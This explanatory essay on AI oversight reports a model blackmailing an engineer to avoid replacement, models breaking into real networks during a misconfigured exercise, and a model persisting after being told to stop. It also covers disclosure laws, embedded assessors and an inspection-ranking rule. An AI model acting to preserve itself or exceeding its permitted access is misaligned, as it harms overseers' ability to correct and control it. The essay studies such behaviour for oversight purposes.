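These figures measure how often a model blackmails someone when its position is threatened, it knows a damaging secret and it has few other options. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how often models face that situation, and nobody has a good estimate of that. If one office task in ten million met all those conditions, a 96% rate would mean about one blackmail message per ten million tasks. If companies routinely gave models access to every email and told them to defend a goal at all costs, blackmail could be far more common.

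The Jerusalem Post reported AI misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios", but the figure refers to repeated runs of one scenario, which researchers had built to produce a conflict. The newspaper's wording suggests that nearly any situation would trigger misconduct.

Critics mainly object that the test was unrealistic. The system card says that the designers left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, and that when it had other options it preferred milder methods such as pleading with managers by email. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human motives into the animals' behaviour, and Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in work on AI. The Bureau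 of Investigative Journalism (2026) raised similar doubts about a later test, in which Claude kept reporting a safety problem after a simulated Anthropic chief executive told it to stop. It also questioned Anthropic's incentives in staging such scenes with its own product. A columnist for the technology publisher O'Reilly knew of no case of AI blackmail outside research, but praised Anthropic for publishing results that most developers would rather not disclose.

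Lynch and colleagues tested whether the model was only playing the part that the story called for by asking Claude Opus 4 to state, before acting, whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. If it had only been playing a part, it should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was being tested. The result weakens the role-playing explanation but does not rule it out, because what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

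Anthropic defends staged cases as "concrete anchor points" for otherwise abstract threats. It argues that once developers can point to a model that altered records or hid a code change, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. The blackmail test has partly worked this way. Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But descriptions of the blackmail scenario are now widespread on the internet, which models learn from, so a good score on this test is weaker evidence than a good score on an unfamiliar one.

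Unlike the staged cases, the four break-ins had real targets. An outside partner had built the exercises, and the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error left them online. When Anthropic later altered one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. The company also stresses that the models kept to the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Breaking into a computer on instruction is very different from blackmailing an engineer to avoid replacement, so the break-ins don't directly validate the blackmail test. But they do make it harder to assume that what a model does in an exercise will have no effect outside it.

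Demonstrations like these seem to shape the agenda for frontier risks much as screenshots do for chatbots. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed four months after the system card came out, requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to bring it out. Lawmakers evidently had staged tests in mind, though not necessarily the blackmail test, since several others had made news before it. Some critics call this a distraction from present harms. A more specific worry is that some frontier risks are far easier to stage than others. Researchers can build a fictional office in a few days, but they can't stage competitive pressure between developers, which the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put among the most severe risks.

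### What developers must disclose, and to whom

Three laws require frontier developers to report certain incidents to officials. The EU's AI Act and California's law are in force, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 2027. The European reporting duties apply to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's threshold is ten times higher, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

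| | What officials receive | Deadline for incidents | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Safety frameworks and reports on new models, with redactions, plus a yearly anonymised summary of incidents from 2027 |
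| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | Safety frameworks, with redactions, but no incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents and the steps taken to correct them | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No incident reports; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed |

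California, unusually, requires AI developers to give state officials summaries about their internal use of models, including models that no customer has used. Officials can therefore learn of risks that neither users nor testers could observe. The public can't see these summaries or individual incident reports, because the law exempts both from public records requests.

Frontier developers have to report only a narrow range of events. Mengesha and colleagues write that the two American laws cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control, at a handful of companies. In California, developers have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. They add that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily consider serious. EU reports on frontier models go to the AI Office in Brussels,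 while reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly fall outside California's definition. The four break-ins and the contractors' access to Mythos Preview probably would too, since they injured nobody. The public knows about these events largely because Anthropic chose to publish them. AISI did the same for its own test, and OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September 2026. A company that publishes more will therefore look worse than one that publishes less, until someone can check both.

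The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after discovering the tip, which would have met a 15-day limit. A developer that rarely searches its transcripts will discover few incidents and so will seldom have to report one. Requiring developers to search their transcripts would shorten detection lag more than a tighter deadline would.

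Published safety documents have gaps too. Anthropic says it removes text from its public risk reports that could help people misuse AI, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. An internal team sees the full version, as will some outside reviewers, and the company asks both groups whether the redactions are justified. The table of contents in Anthropic's earlier report shows that a whole appendix is missing, but readers can't tell what it was about.

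### Assessors inside the companies

Late in 2026, two developers began giving outsiders internal access to look for problems. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

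OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Giving outside assessors an employee's access is a form of police-patrol oversight. Australian officials could mislead the ombudsman about Robodebt because he relied on them for information, whereas an assessor with this access can open the files without asking. Agreeing on a scope for the assessment weakens this advantage, since a problem may lie just outside it. These assessors also lack the legal authority of bank examiners and work under agreements with the companies they assess.

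The power to redact matters less if readers can see that something is missing and the assessor can say whether the redaction changed the conclusions. Even a short delay can do a lot of damage, because a warning published two months late may come after the model release it should have informed.

Even with full access, six people can't monitor AI systems effectively by reading transcripts at random. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, four of which contained a break-in. If the six people read 10,000 of those transcripts, their chance of finding even one break-in would be about one in 12,000. They would do better to test the company's search, for example by planting known cases of misconduct among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

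### Harm unseen and harm that has not happened

"Hidden" means different things for welfare scoring and for frontier AI risks. In Rotterdam and Michigan, people had already lost money or faced investigation, and the evidence was in the agencies' files. With a model that might one day help someone build a biological weapon, or sabotage its developer's work, there may be no victims to find. The false tip is closer to the welfare cases because it had already happened and was in the police department's records, even if it did little damage.

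In both cases, outsiders get most of their evidence from the organisation that runs the system. The cases differ in how easily the size of the problem can be estimated. Michigan's reviewers could check a set of fraud findings and count how many were wrong. The risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't be counted this way, and it may be far higher than people think or close to zero. Running more tests helps less than one might expect. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, a failure rate of 0.3% is still compatible with the results at the usual 95% level of confidence, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time. Over a million uses, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which critics of the blackmail scenario dispute.

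Rotterdam's officials had no reason to advertise their model's faults, but AI developers have some reason to publicise alarming abilities, because doing so can make their products sound powerful and their staff responsible. Developers also have reasons to hide embarrassing incidents. Outsiders should therefore check a company's frightening claims as carefully as its reassuring ones.

Openness also carries different risks with frontier AI. When Lighthouse Reports published its findings on Rotterdam's model, the worst likely side effect was that a few claimants might learn how to lower their scores. But full details of how a frontier model broke into a real network could help the next attacker, so some of the confidentiality in the frontier laws would be justified even if every company were honest. Compensation also can't do as much for harms that kill people. Australia's refunds came years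 late and didn't undo the harm, but most of the people it had wrongly billed were still alive to receive them.

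## How oversight could be allocated by expected harm

An inspectorate can check only a few of the AI systems in use. It can choose them by following complaints and headlines, or it can estimate how much harm each inspection would prevent and start with those that would prevent the most for the money spent.

### A rule for ranking inspections

The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. It gives the value of an inspection per unit of cost:

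value = *p* × *H* × *d* × (1 − *a*) / *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a system does serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm, and *d* is the chance that an inspection finds the harm and stops it. *a* is the chance that complaints would have stopped the harm without an inspection, and *c* is the cost of the inspection. *H* can be in any unit, provided the inspectorate uses the same one for every system. Choosing the unit means weighing lost money against lost lives.

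| | *p* | *H* | *d* | *a* | *c* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible system | 0.5 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Hidden system | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 |
| The same hidden system, harder to inspect | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 5 | 3.8 |

The visible system has an expected harm of 50, and an inspection would catch 45 of that. Complaints would have stopped nine-tenths of the 45 without an inspector, so the inspection itself prevents only 4.5. The hidden system has an expected harm of 100. An inspection would catch only half of that, but complaints would have stopped almost none of it, so the inspection prevents 47.5. Dividing by the higher cost of inspecting the hidden system gives 9.5, which is still more than 4.5, so the hidden system comes first.

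If *d* falls to 0.2, the hidden system scores 3.8 and drops behind the visible one. The two are level when *d* is about 0.24. Hidden risks therefore deserve priority only where an inspection can find a fault. An inspector with Rotterdam's code and training data could have found the fault in how the model handled caseworkers' comments, but one with only the city's description of the model probably couldn't have. A law that lets inspectors demand data can change the ranking more than a better estimate of the harm can.

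The value of *a* depends on whether complaints stop the harm, not on whether people complain. Robodebt's victims complained loudly within months, but the government continued the scheme for almost three years. If *a* for the visible system were 0.1 instead of 0.9, its score would rise from 4.5 to 40.5. A well-known system can therefore need an inspector more than an unknown one if nobody is fixing the harm it causes.

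### Guessed inputs and rare catastrophes

For most hidden systems, the inspectorate would have to guess several of these numbers. If its figures for *p*, *H* and *c* in the hidden example were each wrong by a factor of three, and all three errors shifted the score in the same direction, the true value could be anywhere from 0.35 to 257. Independent errors would partly cancel, narrowing the range to between 1.4 and 64, but that still includes the visible system's 4.5, so the ranking could be wrong. If a factor of three covers 95% of the likely error in each figure, the hidden system is the better choice a little over three times in four.

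Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts not to give an estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, a practice they call principled abstention. This is a good rule for publishing figures, but an inspectorate still has to spend its budget, and if it ignores every system whose harm it can't estimate, it treats them all as harmless. An inexpensive first check is often better, as New York's state auditors showed when they assessed compliance with the city's hiring law by reading companies' websites.

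Very rare disasters raise a different problem, because their scores depend on probabilities that nobody has the evidence to estimate. Suppose a frontier model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a harm of 1,000,000, an inspection has a one in ten chance of preventing it, complaints do nothing to prevent it, and the inspection costs 10. The score is 10, slightly above the hidden system's. If the chance of disaster is one in 100, the score is 100 and the model ranks far ahead of everything else. If it is one in 10,000, the score is 1 and the model comes last. Anyone who wants inspectors moved to a particular danger can also raise its score by assuming a larger disaster.

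This doesn't justify ignoring catastrophes, since a real one could outweigh everything else. A government could decide separately how much to spend on them, as it does with defence, and use the rule only to divide that budget. If two developers could each cause a disaster of about the same unknown size, *H* cancels out, and inspectors can compare the developers on the other factors. Inspectors should also have to describe what an inspection would look for, because if *d* is zero, the product is zero however large *H* is.

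### Lists of systems

An inspectorate can't rank a system it doesn't know about. Several governments now publish registers of the software they use. Britain introduced its version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in November 2021. Public bodies use a template to explain how a tool works, what it is for and how it affects decisions, and the government publishes the record online.

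Few public bodies published records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard while it was voluntary. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. By spring 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Departments still needed some chasing under the mandate. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that an agreement in a meeting doesn't guarantee that teams will send in their records.

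The government says it met its target of publishing a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The target excluded the public bodies attached to those departments and any tools the departments had failed to identify. Councils and other parts of the wider public sector are only encouraged to take part. The official *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows information to be left out of the register if publishing it would harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. Fraud models are obvious candidates for that exemption, although the DWP has published a record for the one it uses on Universal Credit advances.

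Other countries' lists have larger gaps. The Netherlands opened a register in December 2022. In October 2024, its Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations were using or testing 433 AI systems. About 5% of those systems were in the register. US federal agencies have had to publish inventories since an executive order of December 2020, but Congress's auditors found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of 20 agencies in 2023. Australia required most federal agencies to publish a statement on their use of AI from February 2025. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) described University of Sydney research showing that many statements were hard to find or contained little information.

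These figures measure how complete the lists are. Governments have done less to find out whether a register has helped anyone catch a faulty system. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes a March 2026 evaluation of how well the British team's records increase public understanding and trust. But a record can reassure people about a bad system as easily as about a good one. For an inspector, even a dull record makes an inspection easier by showing which office to visit and what to ask for.

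### Crash reports

Mandatory reporting has a longer record in automated driving than elsewhere in AI. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes. The requirement covers cars that drive themselves and cars that steer and control their speed while a person watches the road.

The reports have led to investigations. Avride, a small company, ran about 200 automated cars in Texas, each with a person in the driver's seat who could take over. NHTSA opened an investigation on 6 May with the notice *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), which lists 16 crashes the company had reported. In the videos, officials saw cars changing lanes into other vehicles or failing to slow for stopped ones. Only one crash involved an alleged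 injury, and it was minor. A driver in one crash couldn't have known about the other 15, but the regulator had all the reports.

In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which Avride wrote, shows that the company had finished installing the main software fix on 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened. The investigation did make Avride review the incidents together and formally declare a defect. The company also began adding a collision warning in July. But the filing doesn't show whether the duty to report sped up the main fix, so the recall isn't a clear success for reporting.

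The order's main weakness is that a company has to report only the crashes it learns about. Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from a social media post. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company. The cars sent Ford data for its evaluation of the system, but Ford hadn't designed them to send details of a crash.

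Those investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which published its findings in March 2026. It concluded that manufacturers differ in how many crashes they report and where they get their information, so NHTSA's data is probably incomplete. A carmaker with good sensors can therefore look more dangerous than one that collects little data. The NTSB wants new cars with such systems to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that must be reported. Consumer Reports would go further and make any company that can monitor its cars responsible for finding the crashes.

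Companies may also report late or leave things out. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The company amended four reports and paid $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that the agency was auditing numerous reports the company had filed several months or more after the crashes.

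Since a revision in June 2025, companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, according to NHTSA. This saves time, but it also means companies no longer have to state that they know of none. Companies can also ask to keep their description of a crash confidential. If the description is withheld, outside researchers can see when and where the crash happened but not what the car did.

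Even with these faults, researchers can compare crash reports with the distance driven and calculate a rate, which incident databases alone don't allow.

### Inspections, and who pays for them

The best evidence on inspections comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truthtelling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with that system.

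Under the usual arrangement, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

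The experiment tested the package as a whole, so it can't show how much each part mattered. It is still directly relevant to New York's hiring law, under which an employer hires the auditor of its own software. A city could keep the same audit and change only who picks and pays the auditor and who repeats a sample of the calculations.

The same researchers then tested whether more inspections would help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a trial they ran with the state's pollution regulator at 960 factories. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for half of them and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

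The random visits found few of the extreme polluters. The regulator concentrated its own visits on the factories it expected to be dirtiest, which could get ten a year, while half the factories got less than one. Duflo and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that one of these targeted visits cut pollution three times as much as a random one. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each factory polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

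This counts against choosing inspections at random, at least where officials already have some idea of who the offenders are. A pollution inspector can see black smoke and has files from earlier visits. Someone choosing between 200 welfare and hiring systems may have no similar evidence, and targeting would then have less of an advantage. The factories also knew the limit they had to meet, while many AI systems have no agreed standard for an inspector to measure against.

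### Insiders and affected people

Whistleblowers can reveal problems that users and visiting inspectors would miss, as insiders did with Amazon's failed hiring tool. But in Australia, the lawyers' warning about Robodebt stayed inside the government for years.

Protection from dismissal may not be enough to get people to speak up. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim part of the money the government recovers, and 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests rewards matter. Rewards are harder to arrange for AI safety, because there is no recovered money to share after a near miss.

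California's frontier AI law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work has to rely on general employment law. This limit is strange, because some of the most useful witnesses will be people who weren't looking for safety problems.

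Notices to affected people are better at correcting errors in one person's record than at revealing patterns, and New York's experience shows that employers may not send them. Notices can still help victims stop more of the harm themselves. If they raised *a* for the hidden system in the table from 0.05 to 0.3, the value of inspecting that system would fall from 9.5 to 7. The inspector could then look at a system whose victims can't stop the harm themselves.

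### Inspecting internal deployment

Whistleblower protection transfers most easily to developers' internal deployment of AI, because employees are often the only people who see it. The protection would work better if it also covered contractors and engineers outside the safety teams.

A register could also work for AI if it were confidential, since a public list of unreleased models and the systems they can reach might help thieves more than the public. A regulator could record each model in internal use, what it has permission to change and how the company monitors it. California's summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use are a start, but an inspector can't learn from a summary of risks which systems exist.

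The Avride case suggests that incident reports should cover events that injure nobody. Only one of its 16 crashes caused an injury, so if companies had been required to report only injuries, the regulator would have received one report and seen no pattern. California's injury threshold for a loss of control at a frontier developer could hide patterns in the same way. A lower threshold would cover events like the false homicide tip. As with Ford, companies would also need a duty to look for incidents, and they would need to report how much their models had been used so that the regulator could calculate rates.

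Inspection suits AI in one respect, because a developer's logs can preserve what a model did, while a factory's smoke disperses. But the Gujarat auditors' behaviour is a warning that assessors may favour the companies they depend on. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have access under agreements that the companies could decline to renew. If a public body assigned the assessors and had a second team repeat part of their work, a developer would find it harder to pick a lenient one.

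Of these measures, notices are the hardest to apply to hidden harms. If a model hides a flaw in its successor's code, there is no claimant or applicant to notify. The exception is when a model has interacted with a third party's systems, because that party can be notified. The Philadelphia police, for example, clearly wanted to be told sooner.

### The case for following visible harm

Regulators have good reasons to focus on the systems that draw complaints. The harm is already proven, so inspectors don't spend time on systems that turn out to be fine. The public can also understand this choice more easily than one based on a formula's score, which matters to an agency that must defend its budget every year and explain its decisions to grieving parents.

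Regulators also learn from visible cases about problems they hadn't thought to ask about. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. It hit nobody, so there was no crash to report. NHTSA opened an investigation 25 days later, prompted by a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought they had probably done the same thing before.

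That December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, according to NTSB, which is investigating further incidents in Austin in January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents came after the date Waymo gave for completing the update. Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report harm, found a problem that the mandatory reports would have missed.

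The ranking rule already accounts for much of this, because a proven harm has a high *p* and a harm that inspectors understand has a high *d*. The visible system ranks lower in the example only because complaints are expected to stop the harm without inspectors' help. Where complaints don't stop it, as perhaps with the school buses, inspectors following the rule would address the visible harm too.

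The argument about learning also has a limit, because an inspectorate that visits only the systems people complain about will repeat the mistake in Rotterdam's training data, which came partly from people officials already suspected. It will collect records on chatbots and robotaxis and get better at inspecting them, but its estimate of *p* for welfare software will still be a guess.

Public consent is easier to win for a general policy than for each inspection. Voters who have never heard of a particular scoring model can still agree that someone should check such models. In a January 2026 survey by Consumer Reports, 89% of Americans said self-driving car companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators, though few of them are likely to have been in a collision involving a self-driving car.

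### Reserving a share for inspection without complaints

Under a mixed scheme, inspectors would spend most of their time following up complaints and a fixed share on systems nobody has complained about. They could choose some of these systems by the ranking rule and the rest by lottery. The US tax authority does something similar. It picks most returns for audit because something looks wrong, but it also audits a random sample, partly to learn how much cheating its usual methods miss.

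The Gujarat estimate gives a rough idea of how much less harm an agency prevents when it makes some inspections at random. Suppose it can make 100 inspections a year, and a targeted one prevents three units of harm while a random one prevents one. If it targets all 100, it prevents 300 units. If it makes 20 of them at random, it prevents 260, a loss of about 13%. The random inspections make up for this loss if what inspectors learn from them makes the other 80 about 17% more effective. That seems achievable for an agency that knows almost nothing about welfare or hiring software, but less so for one with decades of records. The three-to-one ratio comes from Indian factories, so it may be quite different for AI.

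One year of random inspections wouldn't prove much. If 20 inspections found no serious fault, as many as one system in seven could still be faulty, even if the inspectors never missed anything. After 100 clean inspections, the figure would be about 3%. An agency would therefore need to run the scheme for several years before deciding that its hidden systems were mostly sound and cutting the share.

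The lottery shouldn't draw only from a register, because the worst systems may not be on it. Inspectors could instead draw organisations, such as welfare offices or employers, then visit them and ask what software they use to make decisions about people.

The share of inspection time reserved for systems without complaints would be most at risk just after a scandal, when ministers want every inspector on the case in the news and nobody is defending that share. A legislature could write the share into law and make the agency explain publicly when it falls short. The agency would still need room to respond to emergencies, for instance by borrowing inspectors for a few months and making up the missed inspections later.
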